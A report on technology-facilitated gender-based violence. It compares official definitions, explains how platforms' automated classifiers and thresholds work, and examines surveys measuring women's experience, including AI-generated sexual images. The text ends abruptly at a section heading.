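# Online gender-based violence: definition, measurement, automated detection and policy

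## What online gender-based violence is and how platforms screen for it

Online gender-based violence is abuse that people commit, or make worse, with digital technology and direct at others because of their gender. UN bodies and many researchers call it technology-facilitated gender-based violence, or TFGBV. It falls disproportionately on women and on gender non-conforming people, as an expert group that UN Women convened in 2022 acknowledged. No legal or universally agreed definition exists, a gap that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes in its factsheet *Tech-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026). The lists of conduct that different organisations draw up overlap heavily all the same. The main forms are:

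- threats, as when a stranger writes to a councillor that he will be waiting outside her office;
- sexual harassment, such as a run of explicit messages to a woman who streams video games;
- stalking, for instance by a former partner who follows a woman's movements through a location app on her phone;
- doxxing, the publication of private details such as a home address or the name of a child's school;
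- coordinated pile-ons, in which many accounts descend on one person at once, say after a forum has passed round a link to a journalist's article;
- non-consensual intimate images, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person that somebody creates or shares without that person's consent, whether a genuine photograph that an ex-boyfriend kept or a fake that a classmate made with AI;
- gendered disinformation, false stories that trade on sexist stereotypes, like an invented affair to explain a minister's promotion.

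Women report sexual harassment and stalking most often, according to UN Women's *Digital abuse, trolling, stalking, and other forms of technology-facilitated violence against women* (2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also counts gendered disinformation as a form of online gender-based violence, because its purpose is often to drive women out of public life and because the attacks on women politicians and journalists tend to be sexual.

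Even good screening of individual posts can catch only some of these forms of abuse. A threat or a published address sits in a single post, where software can look for it. A pile-on may consist of two thousand replies that are each rude at worst but together are abusive because there are so many of them. An invented affair looks like any other gossip to someone who doesn't know it is false, and a man who tracks someone through a location app posts nothing.

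### AI as a source of abuse

AI now produces some of this abuse and also does much of the screening for it. The best-known tools for producing it are nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Mainstream products can do this too. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how, in late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could have its chatbot, Grok, undress real people in photographs by typing a short request. The victims included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, and the images were made from ordinary photos that were already online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). Older forms of image abuse required an intimate picture to steal or leak, but these tools need only a photo of someone's face, so almost anyone with a public profile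 is exposed.

AI can also automate other forms of abuse. *How AI is Exacerbating Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls* (Cerise, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), a paper for UN Women, describes bots that spread disinformation faster than human trolls could, and scraping tools that collect scattered personal details for doxxing. Language tools can identify posts in which a woman discusses sexual harassment or calls out misogyny, which makes her easier to target. Some attackers generate threats from the victim's own words and data. For most of these uses, the paper describes what the tools can do but not how often people use them that way. UN Türkiye reported that in a 2025 survey led by the researcher Julie Posetti, nearly one in four of the women human rights defenders, activists and journalists who took part had experienced AI-assisted online violence, such as deepfake imagery.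 These women have public roles, so the share among women in general could be quite different.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose someone replies to an article by a journalist named Lina with her street address and a call for somebody to hurt her. This example comes from *Can machine learning help stop gender-based violence online?* (2026) by Meedan, a non-profit that builds detection tools with partners in Jordan, Kenya and Nigeria. Platforms handle such a reply in different ways. The outline below mostly follows the process that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has described publicly.

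The post can enter the process through an automatic scan or a user's report. Meta's systems check content against the company's rules when someone posts it (Meta (2024), *How Meta prioritizes content for review*). That scan has been narrower since January 2025, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations and that Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones (Zuckerberg (2025), *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*). The filters would presumably still cover a call to violence that includes an address. A sexist insult under the same article may well stay up until Lina or one of her readers reports it, so she may have to read the abuse before anyone acts on it.

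In an automatic scan, a model called a classifier gives a post a label, or a score for how likely it is to be abusive, such as 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the process Meta describes in *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate system then chooses whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer.

That choice depends on a threshold, the score above which the platform acts, and a platform can have more than one. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes hate-speech classifiers that could send a post to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. If the two thresholds were 0.70 and 0.95, Lina's post would go to a reviewer.

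Meta ranks cases for human review by severity, among other factors, rather than by order of arrival. Reviewers make the final decision, and Meta trains its models on thousands of these decisions. If reviewers habitually misjudge posts in a dialect, the classifier is likely to make the same mistakes.

Humans are doing less of the review. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI already did about half of Meta's content review by June 2026. The company aimed to have AI do more than 90% of the work for some content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. So where an older description of the process mentions "human review", a second, larger model may now do that step.

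If a platform decides that a post breaks its rules, it can remove the post, reduce its reach, cover it with a warning screen or penalise the account, up to suspension. Reducing reach helps a fair amount against an insult, but much less when a post reveals someone's address, because the few people who still see it may include someone who would use the address to do harm.

The person who posted can appeal. Meta states in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. Both claims could be accurate if many appeals never reach the final decision.

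### Three kinds of automated system

Platforms combine several technologies in that process, and they fail in different ways.

To train a text classifier, annotators, the people who label posts for training and testing, mark thousands of posts as abusive or harmless. The model learns the patterns that separate the two groups. Meedan's classifier should pass a sentence saying that Lina's last article was terrible, and flag the one that gives her address and calls for people to hurt her. As OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier has to infer the policy from the labelled examples. It is fast and costs little to run, but it has to be retrained when the policy changes, and it reproduces any gaps in the labels. Meedan's team began with definitions taken mainly from Western academic literature and found that these missed slurs and coded expressions used in the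 communities where its partners work. The team now labels in rounds. After each round, it selects the posts that are hardest for the current model to classify, has annotators label them, and retrains the model.

The second kind is a large language model that takes a written policy as part of its input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, receives the policy and the post together and produces a verdict with its reasoning. Platforms can change the rule by editing the policy, which helps when the vocabulary of abuse shifts quickly. The approach also suits platforms that have too few examples to train a classifier. However, these models are slower and more expensive to run, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the slower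 model examines. Kayyali notes that by January 2025 Meta had begun using language models as a second check on some posts before acting on them.

In hash matching, the platform computes a compact fingerprint of an uploaded image and compares it with the fingerprints of images already reported, without judging what the image means. This works well against pictures that people upload repeatedly, but it cannot detect a new fake that nobody has reported yet.

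Even matching involves a choice about how strict to be. Meta illustrates this with three versions of an image of a health headline: the misleading original, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A person sees at once that the screenshot should come down with the original and that the accurate version should stay. A system that matches too loosely will remove the accurate version as well, while one that matches too strictly will miss the screenshot because of the menu bar.

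### Measuring the mistakes

Three measures describe how well a classifier performs, and an invented example shows how they relate. A classifier scores 100 posts, of which 20 are abusive and 80 are harmless, and the platform flags those that score above its threshold.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts flagged (of 20) | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Harmless posts flagged (of 80) | 2 | 8 | 28 |
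| Recall | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Precision | 83% | 67% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 10% | 35% |

Recall is the share of abusive posts that the system finds. At the middle threshold it finds 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate because both count the same eight wrongly flagged posts. A reviewer opening a flagged post needs the precision to judge how likely it is to be abusive, while someone who has written a harmless post needs the false-positive rate to judge how likely it is to be flagged. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all posts that are abusive before filtering, which on a real platform is usually far below the 20% in this example.

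Companies seldom publish all three. Kayyali warns that a platform could call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several measurements. For example, Meta said in November 2026 that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations, in a statement reproduced in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). The second figure is about recall, but the statement doesn't specify whether the first covers only wrongful removals or also missed violations. Meta was responding to a Guardian story in which employees said the systems handle nuance badly, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should have stayed. The systems could improve on average and still do worse in some languages, so Meta's figures don't refute its employees. The employees' accounts don't show that the averages are wrong either,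 because they don't include counts.

The table shows a problem that runs through the whole subject, which is that a lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless speech. The trade-off gets worse as the threshold falls. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 catches six more abusive posts and flags six more harmless ones, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3 catches only three more abusive posts and flags twenty more harmless ones. This pattern is usual because most low-scoring posts contain few signs of abuse that the classifier can detect.

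If there are enough human reviewers, they can clear some of the harmless posts that a system flags before they are removed. Where the system acts alone, every false positive becomes over-removal, the loss of speech that breaks neither the law nor the platform's rules. A better classifier can raise recall and lower the false-positive rate together, as Meta claims its new systems do, but somebody still has to choose the threshold for any given classifier. In January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta would require much higher confidence before taking content down, which is a move to the left in the table. He acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff", but said that fewer innocent people would lose posts and accounts.

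The two errors often affect the same person, because a woman who needs protection may also want to speak. If Lina posts a copy of the threat to show her readers, her post contains the same words as the original, so a threshold low enough to flag the man's post may also flag hers.

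## How official definitions set the scope

Recall, precision and the false-positive rate all depend on which posts someone has decided are abusive, so the same classifier can score well under one definition and poorly under another. Official definitions differ, mostly because official bodies write them for different purposes.

### The UN Women draft, part by part

In November 2022, UN Women convened a 29-member expert group that included statisticians, researchers and government officials. The group wanted a definition that would let countries collect comparable data. It defined technology-facilitated violence against women as any act that involves digital tools and results, or is likely to result, in harm.

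The definition starts with "any act", which makes it very broad. The group left out examples such as cyberstalking because a list would become outdated as technology changed. It also wanted to cover people who pass abuse on, so under the definition, someone who forwards a non-consensual intimate image commits an act of violence, as does the person who first shared it.

The definition requires that the act be "committed, assisted, aggravated, or amplified" by the use of technology. This wording includes violence that begins offline, as when a man who abuses his wife at home also tracks her car. The group named the tools rather than the place where abuse happens because spyware and GPS trackers don't need an online space. It added "other digital tools" after "information communication technologies" because the older term seemed to leave out things like self-driving cars.

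The harm can be physical, sexual, psychological, social, political or economic, and the definition also covers other infringements of rights and freedoms. Social harm includes humiliation and ostracism. Political harm includes a woman no longer voicing her views, and economic harm includes her being unable to find work because posts about her remain online. Likely harm is enough to meet the definition, so nobody has to show that harm occurred.

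The UN Women definition does not state that the act must be gender-based. It relies on the term being defined, "violence against women", which earlier international texts explain as violence directed at a woman because she is a woman, or violence that affects women disproportionately. Without that background, the wording would cover a phishing email used to steal money from a pensioner's bank account. Someone who copies the definition into a moderation policy or a guide for annotators might read it that way, though experts would not. The Council of Europe's *Accountability for technology-facilitated violence against women and girls* (2026), a recommendation to member states, builds on the UN Women wording and adds the gender basis by requiring an act "of gender-based violence" that "impacts women or girls".

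The UN Women text remains a draft. In July 2023 UN Women described it as work in progress, intended for statistical purposes. The UN Statistical Commission later asked UN Women, the World Health Organization and UNFPA, the UN's agency for sexual and reproductive health, to propose a full measurement framework. The roadmap in UN Women, WHO and UNFPA's *Technology-facilitated Violence against Women* (2025) includes regional consultations, a global online consultation and a pilot. The first discussion question in UN Women's *Progress towards a statistical framework for measuring technology-facilitated violence against women* (2026), a note for a March 2026 meeting, was still about definitional gaps.

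UNFPA's 2021 definition, as UN Women reproduces it, covers an act of violence that someone carries out or worsens with digital technology "against a person on the basis of their gender". This excludes phishing emails and allows for male victims. The definition has no harm clause, so whoever applies it must decide what counts as violence and then whether gender was the reason. The reason can be hard to establish. A man who tracks his former wife might insist that he does it because she left him, not because she is a woman. A definition that also includes violence affecting women disproportionately avoids the argument about his motives.

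### What a prosecutor has to prove

The European Union's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024) defines violence against women broadly, much as the definitions above do, to include physical, sexual, psychological and economic harm. This definition helps determine who is entitled to support and protection as a victim. The crimes in the directive are much narrower. Its online offences cover only the conduct that EU legislators considered most serious, and all require intent.

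| Offence | Conduct | What else the prosecutor must show |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing intimate or manipulated material | Making sexual images of a person public without consent, including fakes | Serious harm is likely |
| Cyber stalking | Using technology to monitor a person's movements and activities | The surveillance is repeated or continuous, and serious harm is likely |
| Cyber harassment by threats | Threatening a person, at least with a crime | The conduct is repeated or continuous, and likely to make the person seriously fear for their own safety or that of dependants |
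| Cyber harassment in a group | Joining others in public threats or insults against a person | Serious psychological harm is likely |
| Cyberflashing | Sending someone unsolicited images of genitals | Serious psychological harm is likely |
| Doxxing | Publishing someone's personal data without consent | The purpose is to incite others to cause physical or serious psychological harm |
| Cyber incitement | Publicly inciting violence or hatred against a group defined by gender, or one of its members | Countries may also require a likely disturbance of public order, or threatening, abusive or insulting conduct |

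These conditions exclude much of what UN Women's draft would count. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on his phone does not commit the image offence, because the offence requires him to make the picture public. Threatening to publish it to make her do something is an offence, however. When the man posted Lina's address, his call to hurt her was evidence of his purpose. If he had posted the address without comment, a prosecutor would have to find that evidence elsewhere.

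The European Union's *Directive 2024/1385* (2024) sets a minimum, and countries can go further. Member countries have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law, except for Denmark, which is not bound by it.

### Why one definition cannot do every job

Suppose a woman receives a message from an unknown account: "Saw you at the station again. Nice coat." It is the fifth such message in a month, and she has changed her route to work. A statistician wants her to be able to report this in a survey. The survey only has to record what happened to her, and a definition that covered only crimes would miss much of it.

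Criminal prosecution needs a more precise definition. People must be able to know beforehand what the law forbids, and a court must be able to test each element of the offence against evidence, such as who sent the messages, whether the sender was really following the recipient, and whether serious harm was likely. The Council of Europe therefore asks for legal definitions that are "clear, precise and technology neutral", although its own general definition is broad and lets countries decide which acts it covers.

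A moderator may see only the message, which on its own is a remark about a coat. So a moderation rule has to rely on what is visible in a post, such as a threat, a slur or a published address, and perhaps a little of the surrounding conversation. A classifier that scores posts one at a time has the same limitation. Platforms can also be stricter than the criminal law, for example by banning a single obscene insult that no prosecutor would take to court.

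Problems arise when a definition written for one purpose is used for another. "Likely to result in political harm" can describe what researchers want to measure, but it gives a moderator almost nothing to check a post against. Brazil has come closer than most countries to reusing a definition in this way.

### Brazil's decree and the objection to it

Brazil's definition appears in the Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), a presidential decree on protecting women online. It covers "crimes or unlawful acts", including omissions, committed against women because of their sex that cause death, or physical, sexual, psychological, political or economic harm or suffering, in any area of their lives. Technology may have played any role in the act, from instigating it to aggravating it.

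The decree then gives nine examples, most of them tied to existing statutes. They include threats, digital stalking, psychological violence using AI-altered images or sound, political violence against candidates and women in elected office, and crimes that spread hatred of women. The list opens with "such as", so other acts can also meet the definition. The Brazilian text is stricter than UN Women's draft in that the act must already be unlawful and must actually cause harm or suffering. Platforms must also take down content that meets the Brazilian definition when they receive a valid notice, a use that UN Women's draft was never meant to have.

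The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, objects that the wording is too broad. It warns that the definition will guide how platforms handle takedown notices and could lead them to censor legitimate criticism. For example, if a politician's support collapsed after an investigation into her expenses, she would have suffered politically, and probably psychologically and economically too, and digital technology would have spread the story.

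EFF quotes the decree's definition from "any act, conduct, or omission" onward, leaving out the words just before, which limit it to crimes and unlawful acts committed because of a woman's sex. The full definition doesn't cover a lawful investigation into a politician's expenses, however much she suffers from it.

That answers the strongest reading of the objection, but some concerns remain. "Unlawful acts" covers more than crimes, and a platform has to decide whether a post is unlawful before any judge has looked at it. The Brazilian government also makes the limit less clear in its guidance for women, where it asks readers to understand digital violence broadly, as "any act, conduct or omission" that causes the listed kinds of suffering. Women who rely on that description could reasonably report lawful posts.

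A companion decree that the president signed on the same day, the Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), addresses this concern more fully. A platform may leave a post up if careful analysis leaves reasonable doubt that the content is criminal, weighed against the gravity of the crime. It must consider the context and any informative, educational, critical, satirical or parodic purpose. When it removes something, it must tell the author why and how to appeal. It must also take steps against people who abuse the notice system. For offences against honour such as defamation, the most likely complaint against a harsh critic, platforms are liable only if they disobey a court order. EFF itself considers the rules on notification and appeal helpful.

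It is unclear how fully these safeguards apply under Decree 12,976. The decree has its own reasonable-doubt clause and rules on giving reasons and hearing appeals. It doesn't repeat the exception for offences against honour, or the companion decree's passage on satire and context, which is attached to one specific article. Regulators may well read the two decrees together. Even then, the reasonable-doubt clause allows a platform to keep a post but doesn't require it to, so a cautious company with only hours to respond might still delete it.

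### Three posts

Three invented posts show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a man writes to a journalist that he will rape her when she leaves work. In the second, a user jokes, without addressing anyone, that car parks need wider bays because women drive. In the third, a user writes that the health minister, a woman, is incompetent, has ruined the hospitals and should resign.

| | Rape threat | Joke about women drivers | Criticism of the minister |
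|---|---|---|---|
| UN Women draft | Yes | Doubtful, as harm from one joke is hard to show | Fits the literal wording, but not its purpose |
| UNFPA definition | Yes | No, as it targets no particular person | No |
| European Union offences | Only if the threats are repeated | No | No, unless it joins an insulting pile-on |
| Brazilian decree | Yes | Probably not | No, unless it is unlawful and based on her sex |
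| Moderator who sees one post | Remove | Depends on the platform's rules | Leave up |

The rape threat is the easiest of the three cases for a moderator to judge, because the words alone are enough. But a single threat does not meet the EU's definition of the harassment offence, which requires repeated or continuous conduct. A country that punishes single threats under its own law can still prosecute the man, and the journalist would then have a victim's rights under the directive. In Brazil, the decree's examples include a single threat against a woman because of her sex.

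Whether the joke counts depends on whether the category is sexism or violence. The Council of Europe's recommendation defines sexism to include words that are based on the idea that a group is inferior because of its sex and that reinforce stereotypes. The joke fits that description fairly well. But the recommendation treats sexism as a root cause of violence, so a sexist remark isn't automatically a violent act. A classifier trained to find sexism should flag this post, but one trained to find online gender-based violence probably shouldn't. A platform that used a sexism classifier to remove gender-based violence would also delete many jokes that are sexist but not violent.

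The setting can also change the answer. If three hundred people post the joke under a video of a named woman crashing her car, the EU's group harassment offence may apply, provided the posts are likely to cause her serious psychological harm.

The danger in the minister's case is that definitions will be read literally. Her critic used a digital tool and may well cause political and economic harm, since he wants her to lose her job. His post falls outside UN Women's draft only because of an unstated requirement that the act be based on gender. The EU's group offence also has no gender condition, and its article does not explicitly protect free expression, as the provisions on the image offence do. If thousands of people call the minister incompetent in one evening, whether the offence covers their posts depends mainly on whether they are insulting or threatening and likely to cause serious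 psychological harm.

Brazil's example of political violence refers to candidates and elected officials, so it would not cover a minister appointed by the president. The general definition could still apply if her critics broke the law because of her sex. If the critic had added that running hospitals is no job for a woman, that remark would have a gender basis, but the rest of his post would still be ordinary political criticism, the kind of speech that democracies protect most strongly. A moderator would then have to decide how to treat a post that contains both.

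### Men, LGBTQ+ people and false stories

UNFPA's definition covers violence against "a person", so it can include men and LGBTQ+ people who are attacked because of their gender. UN Women's experts kept the term "violence against women" to match existing surveys and the Sustainable Development Goals, but noted that "gender-based violence" could replace it. They left out girls, mainly because researchers usually survey women from the age of 15 and use different methods and safeguards for children.

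The EU directive limits the term "violence against women" to violence against women and girls, but defines a victim as any person "regardless of their gender". A man whose former partner publishes intimate pictures of him is therefore protected by the same offence as a woman. Judges may also be able to treat intent to punish someone for their sexual orientation as an aggravating circumstance.

Brazil's decree on women excludes men, and its phrase "condition of the female sex" leaves unclear whether trans women qualify. The companion decree covers incitement to discrimination over sexuality or gender identity, including homophobic and transphobic conduct. A gay man facing such incitement would have to rely on the companion decree.

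Abuse of men that uses female slurs is harder to classify. A footballer who misses a penalty might receive hundreds of messages calling him a bitch. The target is a man, but the insult treats womanhood as shameful. The International Center for Research on Women's definition, which UN Women also reproduces, includes harm done "by enforcing harmful gender norms", and that fits this case well. UNFPA's wording might fit, if abusing a man for being insufficiently manly counts as abuse on the basis of his gender. Brazil's decree on women doesn't fit. If a classifier flags the message, it makes a correct detection under one definition and a false positive under another. Annotators need an instruction on such cases before they start, though they may still disagree with each other.

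With gendered disinformation, the difficulty is proving falsehood and motive. The European Parliamentary Research Service defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading material created and spread for profit or to deceive. To apply this definition to the story of a minister's invented affair, someone must establish that the affair didn't happen and that whoever spread the story did so for profit or to deceive. The definition excludes a reader who passes the rumour on simply because they believe it, though their post can harm the minister as much as the original did.

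The EU directive has no separate offence of gendered disinformation. Prosecutors could use the group harassment or incitement offences in some cases, but neither depends on whether a story is false. In Brazil, the invented affair would most naturally be treated as defamation. The companion decree makes a platform's liability for defamation depend on a court order, so the story may do most of its damage before a judge rules.

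## Surveys of women's experience

Most of what researchers know about how many women experience online gender-based violence comes from surveys of women. The usual estimate is 16 to 58%, which UN Women's *FAQs* (2024) credits to the Institute of Development Studies in Britain. The range is wide because its lowest and highest figures come from surveys that asked different women about different things.

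### Where 16% and 58% come from

Hicks (2021), in *Global evidence on the prevalence and impact of online gender-based violence (OGBV)*, compared five recent surveys in a rapid review for the UK government:

| Where | Which women | How researchers reached them | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Adults | Representative, weighted sample | Online sexual harassment, as each woman understood it | 16% |
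| Five African cities | Aged 18 to 65, online at least weekly | Convenience sample, face to face | Online gender-based violence, after a discussion with the interviewer | 28% |
| Six cities and towns in southern India | College students aged 19 to 23 | Anonymous questionnaire | Online sexual harassment, including stalking and doxxing | 31% |
| 180 countries | Young women and girls | Social media accounts of the organisers | Online abuse, including threatening messages | 52% |
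| 22 countries | Aged 15 to 25 | Survey firms' existing pools | Harassment on social media | 58% |

The lowest figure is from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and the highest is from Plan International, a charity for girls' rights. Differences in respondents' ages and in question wording could account for much of the gap. In the same Pew survey, the 16% rises to 33% among women under 35, and 38% of women of all ages report online harassment of any kind.

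Estimates of how many women experience online abuse depend heavily on which behaviours the questionnaire lists. In a 2023 review of data collection, UN Women and WHO found that most national surveys on violence against women had only one to three questions about technology. Albania's 2019 survey, for example, asked women whether anyone other than a husband or boyfriend had sent or shown them sexual pictures that upset them, and 1.4% said yes. Two British advocacy groups gave women a list of 28 behaviours, and 38% reported online abuse. The countries and samples also differed, but a longer list gives people more chances to remember an incident and recognise it as abuse.

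Results also depend on whether a survey asks about a woman's whole life or only the past 12 months. If a former partner published a woman's intimate photos in 2019, that incident counts towards the lifetime figure in a 2026 survey but not the past-year figure. Lifetime figures are therefore a poor test of whether a new law or a better classifier has helped, because they still include women who were abused before it was introduced.

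Random sampling gives everyone in a population a known chance of selection, so people with bad experiences aren't over-represented merely because they are keener to answer. The 180-country survey lacked this protection because it recruited through a link that a women's organisation shared on social media. Its 52% may well be too high for young women in general.

Finally, researchers have to decide whose experiences to count. UN DCO's *On and Beyond the Screen* reports that more than half of women in Europe and Central Asia have experienced digital violence, but the figure covers only adult women who use digital technologies. An 18-country survey supported by IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research, found a share of about six in ten in a group that also included transgender, non-binary and non-heterosexual people. Surveys of internet users also leave out women who went offline because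 of abuse, and women can't report abuse they don't know about, such as a colleague passing round their photos. These omissions make the figures too low, while self-selection tends to make them too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### When surveys also ask men

In a widely quoted 2021 study by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, 38% of women said they had personally experienced online violence, and 85% had seen it directed at other women. The researchers surveyed only women with internet access, so the figures can't be used to compare how much abuse women and men experience.

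Mexico's national statistics institute asks both women and men about 13 kinds of cyberharassment in a household survey of internet users aged 12 and over. In the 2021 edition, 22.8% of women and 20.6% of men reported at least one kind, according to UN Women and WHO. The sexes differed mainly in the kind of harassment they reported. Women were more likely to report sexual advances (32.3%) and unwanted sexual content (32.1%). Those percentages must refer to women who reported harassment, since they are higher than the share of all women who reported any. The survey could still understate the gap between women and men, because interviewers on technology surveys may be men and often lack training in asking about violence, and some women will not disclose sexual harassment to such interviewers.

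Pew found that men in the United States were more likely than women to report online harassment (43% against 38%), including offensive names (35% against 26%) and physical threats (16% against 11%). But 47% of the women who had faced harassment thought their gender was the reason, compared with 18% of the men. Multiplying these shares gives about 18% of all women and 8% of all men who believed they had been harassed because of their gender. UNFPA's definition, which requires that an act target someone on the basis of gender, would count only these cases.

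The pattern is similar for intimate images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries and found that 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse, which includes threats to share intimate images. Men and women reported it at similar rates, but women reported greater harm. Men are more often victims of some forms. The New Daily (2024) reported that 18.8% of men and 13.1% of women in Australia said they had experienced sextortion, in which someone threatens to share intimate images unless the victim pays or complies.

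A yes-or-no survey question counts one crude message the same as a year of threats. Prevalence is therefore a weak guide to which sex suffers more, and an even weaker guide to what platforms should look for first.

### Sexual images made with AI

In a 2026 survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, about 7% said that, since they turned 18, someone had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them without consent, had shared such an image, or had threatened to (Xinhua, *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse*, 2026). The rate was 10.2% among men and 3.8% among women, but women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety and damage to their mental and physical health.

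The higher rate among men may surprise many people, since the best-known victims of nudification tools are women. This could be partly because the survey counted threats, and men report more sextortion in at least some countries. A blackmailer who once needed to trick a man into sending a nude picture can now make one from his profile photo.

The method could also have affected the result. Sago, a market research firm, recruited the participants online, according to PsyPost. In surveys of this kind, a few careless respondents can noticeably inflate the rate of an uncommon experience. If 2% of participants said yes to everything, they would make up more than a quarter of the 7%. The survey could also count only images that victims knew existed and knew AI had produced, so it would miss a fake nude that stays in a private group chat. If such images mostly show women, the women's rate is too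 low.

A second survey makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of the sample. Researchers in Australia surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18, a nationally representative sample according to ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*. Girls reported more online sexual victimisation overall, but boys were significantly more likely to be targets when AI was involved, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026). AI was involved in more than a quarter of cases where someone shared sexual images without consent. At least one in 25 participants had experienced AI-related victimisation or had a close friend who had, so the share who were victims themselves must be smaller.

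Only 13.2% of the young victims had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline what had happened, while 18.7% had told an AI chatbot. Official reports would therefore miss most of these cases, which is a good reason to run surveys despite their faults.

*Misogyny by Design* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that 51% of victims in the three-country survey of adults had deleted social media accounts or changed their privacy settings. Tighter privacy settings may only be a sensible precaution, but people who delete an account leave a place where they used to speak.

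### Women in public life

That kind of withdrawal is a central subject of *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of women whose work depends on speaking in public. The study surveyed human rights defenders, activists, journalists and other public communicators for UN Women. The survey ran from 27 August to 13 November 2025 in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Of the 1,588 valid responses, 874 were complete enough to analyse, and the published results cover the 641 of these that came from women, who were from 119 countries.

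Seven in ten of these women had experienced online violence in the course of their work. About four in ten had experienced offline attacks, abuse or harassment that they linked to online violence. The earlier figure of nearly one in four for AI-assisted violence also comes from this survey. In April 2026, the second instalment of *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) added figures on images, health and self-censorship.

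| | All women | Journalists and media workers | Human rights defenders and activists | Writers and other public communicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online violence at work | 70% | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Offline harm linked to it | 41% | 42% | 44% | 44% |
| AI-assisted online violence | 24% | 19% | 28% | 30% |
| Personal images shared without consent | 12% | 9% | 15% | 15% |
| Deepfakes or manipulated images | 6% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
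| Anxiety or depression linked to online violence | 24% | 25% | 26% | 39% |
| Self-censorship on social media | 41% | 45% | 43% | 50% |
| Self-censorship at work | 19% | 22% | 20% | 26% |

Women could choose more than one profession, and those who did appear in several columns, so the overall figure can be lower than that of every group. The last column represents only about 120 women, so its percentages are the least stable.

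24% of women reported AI-assisted violence and 6% reported deepfakes or other manipulated images, so deepfakes can account for only a minority of the AI-assisted violence. The rest could include automated accounts or threats written with a chatbot. The true share of women who experienced AI-assisted violence could be higher or lower than 24%, because the question was worded "to the best of your knowledge" and a target can seldom tell whether a person or a program wrote a message.

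Some of the abuse also happens in private messages, where moderation and classifiers that cover only public posts can't detect it. Unwanted sexual advances by private message, including unsolicited intimate images, affected 27% of the women, more than four times the share affected by deepfakes and other manipulated images.

### What the Tipping Point survey can't show

Posetti and colleagues recruited through organisations and professional networks chosen as likely to include the women they wanted to reach, and participants passed the survey on to others. This is a reasonable way to find activists in 119 countries, because no list exists for drawing a random sample. But nobody knows how many women saw the invitation and ignored it, or how their experiences differed. Women who had suffered abuse may have been more willing to complete a long questionnaire about it. But those who had already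 left journalism because of abuse would be hard to reach through journalists' networks. The 70% describes the women who answered, and could be too high or too low for women in these professions.

Posetti and colleagues state that the results are "not generalizable" but think it is legitimate to extrapolate many of the patterns. Extrapolating seems fair for the kinds of abuse women described, but much less so for the percentages.

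The finding on offline attacks relies on the women's own judgement that online abuse led to them. A woman who receives threats after publishing an article and then notices a man following her home has good reason to connect the two, but he may never have seen the threats, and the article could have provoked both. The category also includes verbal harassment, so 41% is not the share of women who suffered physical attacks. To show that online abuse leads to offline violence, researchers would need to follow women over time or find out what attackers had read and posted. The figures on anxiety and depression have the same problem, because the cause is usually uncertain even when the diagnosis is not.

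A comparison with a similar 2020 survey of women journalists is more informative, because the two surveys recruited participants in much the same way. The share who had experienced online violence barely changed (73 to 75%, not statistically significant). But the share who linked offline harm to online violence rose from 20 to 42%, and the share who reported to the police doubled from 11 to 22%.

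Such a large increase probably reflects some real change, but the size of that change is uncertain. The significance tests that Posetti and colleagues ran estimate how often two separate random samples would differ this much by chance, and they can't correct for a change in who took part. The team also invited participants from 2020 who had agreed to further research, so the two groups overlap, and women with more serious experiences may have been more willing to return. The offline question had no time limit, so returning participants had five more years of possible incidents to report.

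### Self-censorship and the law

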